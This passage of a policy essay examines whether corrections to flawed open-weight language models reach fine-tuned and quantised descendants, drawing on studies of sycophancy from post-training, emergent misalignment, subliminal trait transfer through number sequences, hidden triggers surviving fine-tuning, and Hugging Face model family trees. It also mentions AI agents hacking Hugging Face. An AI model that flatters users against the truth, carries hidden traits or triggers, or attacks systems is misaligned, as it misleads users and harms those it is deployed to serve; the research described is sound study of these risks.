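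That result concerns how a model responds to dangerous requests. It does not show that harmless fine-tuning gives a model harmful aims, or that a user who never makes such requests will notice any difference. The damage matters more in products such as a children's tutor or a mental-health chatbot, whose builders may be relying on the original model's refusals to protect vulnerable users.

### New unsafe tendencies

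Fine-tuning can also create bad behaviour that the base model hardly showed. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often a misleading cue, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, makes a model abandon a correct answer it would otherwise give. The rate was 5.3% for base models and 57.7% after the first stage of post-training. The developer's own fine-tuning therefore produced most of the flaw, before anyone else modified the model.

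Emergent misalignment is a more surprising case, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task leads it to misbehave across a broad range of questions. To test for it, researchers take a model that behaves acceptably and fine-tune it on one narrow set of examples. They then ask it questions on many other subjects and compare its answers with the original model's.

The effect is broad but uneven. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. A builder may therefore be unable to avoid the problem just by adjusting training settings. The study does not show how often ordinary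 businesses' training data has this effect.

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment:

1. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to have some trait, for instance an obsession with cats.
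2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers. Its answers never mention cats.
3. They fine-tune another model, the student, on those numbers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal. It sometimes names cats, and may do so with the teacher's enthusiasm: "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API, and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later reproduced it in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The explanation could not be checked for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If it is right, subliminal learning is less general than it first seemed. The effect could still matter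 in practice, since LoRA is popular with people who cannot afford to retrain a whole model.

### Inherited flaws, lost safeguards and new flaws

Seger and colleagues write that existing flaws may spread, fixed flaws may return and new ones may arise. They conclude that in all three cases a fix may never reach the products in use. The experiments suggest that this conclusion fits inherited flaws best, because those are the only ones the original developer can correct.

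Publishing a corrected model does not repair models already derived from the flawed one. Each builder has to repeat their fine-tuning on the corrected model or fix their derived model directly. A hidden trigger that survives fine-tuning may be hard to fix directly, because the builder does not know what to look for. Social bias may be easier, because builders can improve their own fine-tuning data without waiting for a corrected model.

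When fine-tuning removes a safeguard, the original model may not be flawed, and a newer version could lose its safeguard the same way when fine-tuned. The builder therefore needs to test the model after fine-tuning, and the original developer can help mainly by finding safety training that survives fine-tuning.

New flaws also arise during adaptation, so recalling the original model would not remove them from products already in use. But the original model can still influence these flaws. Emergent misalignment depends partly on the model before fine-tuning, and some of the biases that Itzhak and colleagues studied became visible only after instruction tuning, though the base model had largely set their direction. A developer might therefore be able to make a model less prone to such flaws before releasing it.

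Fine-tuning a closed model through an API can also pass on flaws, remove safeguards and introduce new flaws. Seger and colleagues hoped the company running the API would catch some of these problems by inspecting the customer's data. But inspectors would probably have approved the harmless datasets that weaken safety training, and the data that spread a love of cats contained only numbers. The company would also have to test the fine-tuned model. If it found a problem, it could stop serving that model, whereas a developer who has published the weights may never learn that the fine-tuned version exists.

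## Whether fixes reach the copies in use, 2024 to 2026

To stop a flaw in a published model from doing harm, someone has to find it, someone has to fix it, and the people running flawed copies have to adopt the fix. Since 2024, outsiders have quickly repaired several faults in open models. There is less evidence on adoption, the step that most worried Seger and colleagues, and most of it is indirect.

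### Repairs by outsiders

Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, fixed bugs in several open models soon after their release, including Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The bugs were mostly in the code and settings around the weights. In Phi-4, for example, one setting specified the wrong marker for the end of an answer. These are ordinary software bugs, and users have good reason to adopt the fixes because they make the models work better.

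Outside scrutiny worked here as Zuckerberg said it would in his 2024 letter, but the fault was of the easiest kind to fix. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity attempted something harder. DeepSeek had published R1 about a month earlier, and on many subjects that the Chinese government censors, the model avoided the question or gave the official line. Perplexity retrained it to answer such questions and published the result as R1 1776. This is good evidence for the benefits of openness, because an outsider changed behaviour that was in the weights and that DeepSeek had shown no wish to change.

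R1 1776 was a new, separate model, so its release did not change existing copies of R1 or models derived from them. Their owners had to hear of it and choose to switch. People may also disagree about whether such a change is a fix, in which case there is no single corrected version for everyone to adopt.

DeepSeek itself released a major update to R1 later in 2025. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the update brought R1 back close to the best closed models, which had pulled ahead. A developer that combines safety fixes with better performance in this way gives users a reason to adopt the fixes, which weakens Seger and colleagues' claim that people will resist them.

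Kapoor and colleagues had acknowledged that missing training data limits scrutiny of open models. It also limits what outsiders can repair. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can still train such a model further to suppress a flaw, as Perplexity did, but they cannot easily remove the data that caused the flaw and retrain the model from scratch.

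### Families of models on Hugging Face

The best data on what happens to a model after release come from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which uses the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Many of these records name a "parent", the model from which the listed model was made by fine-tuning, quantising, merging or adding an adapter (a small set of extra weights). The paper links parents and their descendants into family trees.

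One example is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Its family tree contained 147 models in five generations, including IBM's original. Eighteen were made directly from the original, and thirteen of those were quantised copies, which anyone can remake from corrected weights with standard software. The other five were fine-tuned models. To remake them, their builders would need their own training data and would have to test the results again.

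Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own, so the remaining 128 models in the tree all came from IBM's original through one of those two. If IBM corrected the original and neither of those two builders repeated their fine-tuning on it, the fix would not reach any of the 128 by the same route as the flaw.

Suppose every builder has an even chance of remaking their model whenever its parent improves. A fifth-generation model is four steps from the original, so a correction has about a 6% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of reaching it. The even chance is invented for this example, and a builder several generations down could instead start again from IBM's corrected model, but would lose whatever the builders in between had added.

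Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest model families grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. A developer who corrects a model during the slow early phase can expect most of its eventual descendants to start from the corrected version. If the correction comes after the fast phase, most of the descendants will already have been built from the uncorrected one.

Warnings may also fail to reach people who build with derived models. Developers describe a model's uses, limits and risks in a document called a model card, where a builder would look for known flaws. On average, the original model's card was about twice as long as the derived model's. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that fine-tuning software wrote at least part of the text. A short card may still link to a longer one, but a builder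 who reads only the derived model's card will often learn less than the original developer disclosed.

A licence is one of the few means a developer has of asking for updates, but it can also change when others adapt the model. The licence for early versions of Stable Diffusion told users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, yet developers of derived models switch away from it more often than they switch to it. Among about 320,000 pairs of an original model and one derived from it, 15% had different licences. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the original's terms. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement, but when developers replaced this licence, they most often chose one of two standard licences without that condition.

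This evidence shows how many people would have to act on a correction and how easily they could miss news of it, but not how many do act. Laufer and colleagues did not track whether builders remade their models after a correction. They report that related models resemble each other, but they compared the models' descriptions, so the finding is not evidence that flaws pass from parent to child.

### Withdrawing or replacing a model

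A developer that cannot repair a published model can still stop distributing it. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that the collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 included images of child sexual abuse. Runway, which had hosted the model on Hugging Face, took it down in August 2024. By then people had been downloading it for nearly two years, and other users put copies back on the same site. The removal stopped new downloads from Runway's page but did not affect existing copies or the models made from them.

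More often, a developer releases a better model and users move on, which can happen quickly. The timeline in the lecture *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) shows that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 between February and August 2026. A flaw in GLM-5 may matter less if most users have replaced it within months. But users switch mainly for better performance, so those whose products already work well have less reason to change. The new model may also have the same flaw unless someone has found it and the developer has fixed it.

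Download counts don't measure how many people switch to a fixed version, because a user may download a model once and run it for years, or download it repeatedly for tests and never put it into a product.

### How software and closed models compare

Software has a similar problem with shared components. In 2021 programmers discovered a serious weakness in Log4j, a small open-source library that other programs use to record events. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) describes how this one weakness put governments, banks and critical infrastructure around the world at risk. Fixing the library did not fix the products that contained it, so each supplier or user had to find and replace the flawed version in their own systems.

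Comparing models with software libraries probably makes models seem easier to fix than they are. A corrected library usually does the same job as the old one, so a programmer can often swap it in and run the existing tests. A corrected base model may answer thousands of questions slightly differently, and anyone who has fine-tuned the old one must train and test again. Seger and colleagues' evidence that software users skip patches more often than not may therefore understate the difficulty. But companies replace models often to cut costs or improve performance, whereas an old library can remain unnoticed in a working program for a decade.

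Fixes to closed models do not reach every user at once either. Developers commonly let business customers stay on a specific version for a time, so that their products do not change without warning. A fix in a newer version reaches those customers only when they switch or when the developer retires the old one.

In the worked example of 1,000 products, a closed developer found a flaw on day 60 and fixed every product immediately, for a total of 60,000 product-days of exposure. If the delay kept 400 of the products on the old version for another 90 days, they would add 36,000 product-days and bring the total to 96,000. Open release would then match that total if about 76% of products took the fix, instead of 86%. This helps the case for openness, but the closed developer, unlike the publisher of open weights, still decides when the old version ends.

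Some users of open models can receive fixes much as customers of a closed model do. When Meta released a large open model called Muse Spark Open in October 2026, seven companies offered it through their own APIs. If a corrected version appears, each company can replace the weights for all its customers at once, though Meta cannot force it to. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promotes the model's ability to run entirely on two desktop computers. Someone who runs it at home gains privacy and independence, but no one else can update that copy or know that it needs updating. The argument about unreachable copies therefore applies most strongly to models on users' own machines, and less to open models in general.

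### The positions in 2026

Meta has changed course more than once since Zuckerberg's letter. In July 2025 it said it would have to be careful about what it opened, and in April 2026 it kept a new model, Muse Spark, closed. It returned to open release with Muse Glimmer in August and Muse Spark Open in October. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the October release as version 1.2 of the model Meta had kept closed in April.

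Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public. A developer should do this if it accepts that later corrections may not reach every copy. Meta reports strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured and says the model met its thresholds for release. But those thresholds concern the most severe risks, so meeting them is weak evidence that the model is free of faults such as bias or bad medical advice. Meta also encourages developers to fine-tune the model, and earlier experiments found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training. The extra training is therefore most reliable for people who run the model unchanged.

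Meta also signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The more than 200 companies and organisations that signed it include Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Unsloth. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They also argue that open models allow vulnerabilities to be "discovered and remediated across many teams".

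Both statements can be true. Many teams may each repair the model they use, as Perplexity and Unsloth did, while one team's repair fails to reach the others because copies are hard to trace. The signatories do not explain how a fix would spread, and they base their case for safety on the history of open-source software, as Zuckerberg had. Their point that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect is stronger, because a developer who can fix every copy still cannot fix a flaw that nobody has found.

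Some signatories also stand to profit from openness. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi is sceptical about manifestos of this kind. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, he observes that Nvidia may benefit when many companies run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips, and that Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. He still thinks there are important arguments for openness, including that it makes power less concentrated. A commercial motive is a reason to ask for figures on how often flawed copies get repaired, though it does not make a claim about safety false.

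Hugging Face offered a different argument for openness after OpenAI's AI agents hacked it in July 2026. Its staff used an open model to analyse the attack because their questions triggered the security filters of closed models. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an October article in MIT Technology Review, lists this among the safety advantages some experts see in open models. The case is a good example of defenders needing a model they control. It has no bearing on whether repairs to models spread, because the staff were investigating an attack on a website, not repairing a flaw in a model.

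### Seger's later views

Elizabeth Seger now works on AI policy, including open-source policy, at the Tony Blair Institute, according to its staff page, *Elizabeth Seger*. She told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. Her comment is warmer in tone than the 2023 paper but does not contradict it, since a person can want AI to be a public good and still worry that nobody can recall a flawed model.

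Seger's employers have argued for openness more broadly. She was director of digital policy at Demos before joining the Tony Blair Institute. A 2025 Demos report recommended making models, data and safety tools more accessible, partly because this could make development safer and more transparent, according to Mozilla's summary (2025). The Tony Blair Institute's 2026 paper *Open Source* makes a similar case for countries that cannot afford to compete with the United States and China. Its lead author was Guy Ward-Jackson, according to the Institute's *Open-source AI critical for middle powers’ global standing* (2026). Neither report is good evidence of Seger's own view of the flaw argument.

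The Institute's paper contains one proposal relevant to adoption, which is that governments treat the maintenance of open-source tools as critical infrastructure and pay for it, partly because of what happened with Log4j. Public money could similarly support people who remake and test popular derived models after a correction, which volunteers have little incentive to do. The paper is about software and tools, and does not propose this for model weights.

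### Measures aimed at the gap

Since later repair is so uncertain, one approach is to fix more flaws before anyone can download the weights. Staged release, which Seger and colleagues discussed in 2023, is one way to do this, and *Media Monitor* reports that many experts favour it. While the model is still closed, users can find problems and the developer can correct them for everyone.

Meta's release of Muse Spark resembles a staged release, since customers used closed versions for about six months before Meta released the weights of version 1.2. Meta's announcement gives no example of a flaw that this period helped uncover. Staged release also does little to reveal flaws that appear only when outsiders fine-tune a model, unless the developer lets them fine-tune it while it is still closed.

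Researchers are also trying to build models whose safeguards survive modification. *Media Monitor* mentions training a model without exposing it to harmful data and making its weights resistant to tampering, but adds that a recent study found no current approach that withstands every attack. That result is discouraging for anyone worried about misuse, but it matters less for accidental damage, because a builder who fine-tunes a model for customer service is not trying to remove its safeguards. A method that fails against a determined attacker may still protect that builder, but researchers would need to test it with ordinary fine-tuning to find out.

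Better records of where models come from would help once someone has found a flaw. Researchers can already use Hugging Face's records to trace a model's descendants, as Laufer and colleagues did for Granite, so a developer could use them to warn the builders of derived models. But these records depend on builders naming the parent model, and they leave out the private models that companies run inside their own products. Builders who receive a warning would also still have to fix their own models.

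Legal duties could give whoever runs a copy a reason to install the fix. Defenders of openness, including Kapoor and colleagues, object most to making the original developer liable. The AI Frontiers essay *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that open developers already face an unfavourable legal environment because they have "no custody over their models". It opposes restrictions except where a risk is unacceptable and no cheaper measure would reduce it.

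A duty on whoever modifies or runs the model avoids much of that objection, because those people control their own copies. The European Union has taken a limited step in this direction. Under European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than that, so the rule will not cover most developers who adapt a model like Granite or its derivatives.

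A duty on companies that put a model to use, such as an employer who screens job applicants with it, would reach more of the copies in use. It would help most in cases like this one, where the company has little reason of its own to want a fix. To enforce it, a regulator would need to know which version of which model a product runs on. The shrinking model cards that Laufer and colleagues found suggest this will often be hard to find out for models several generations from the original.
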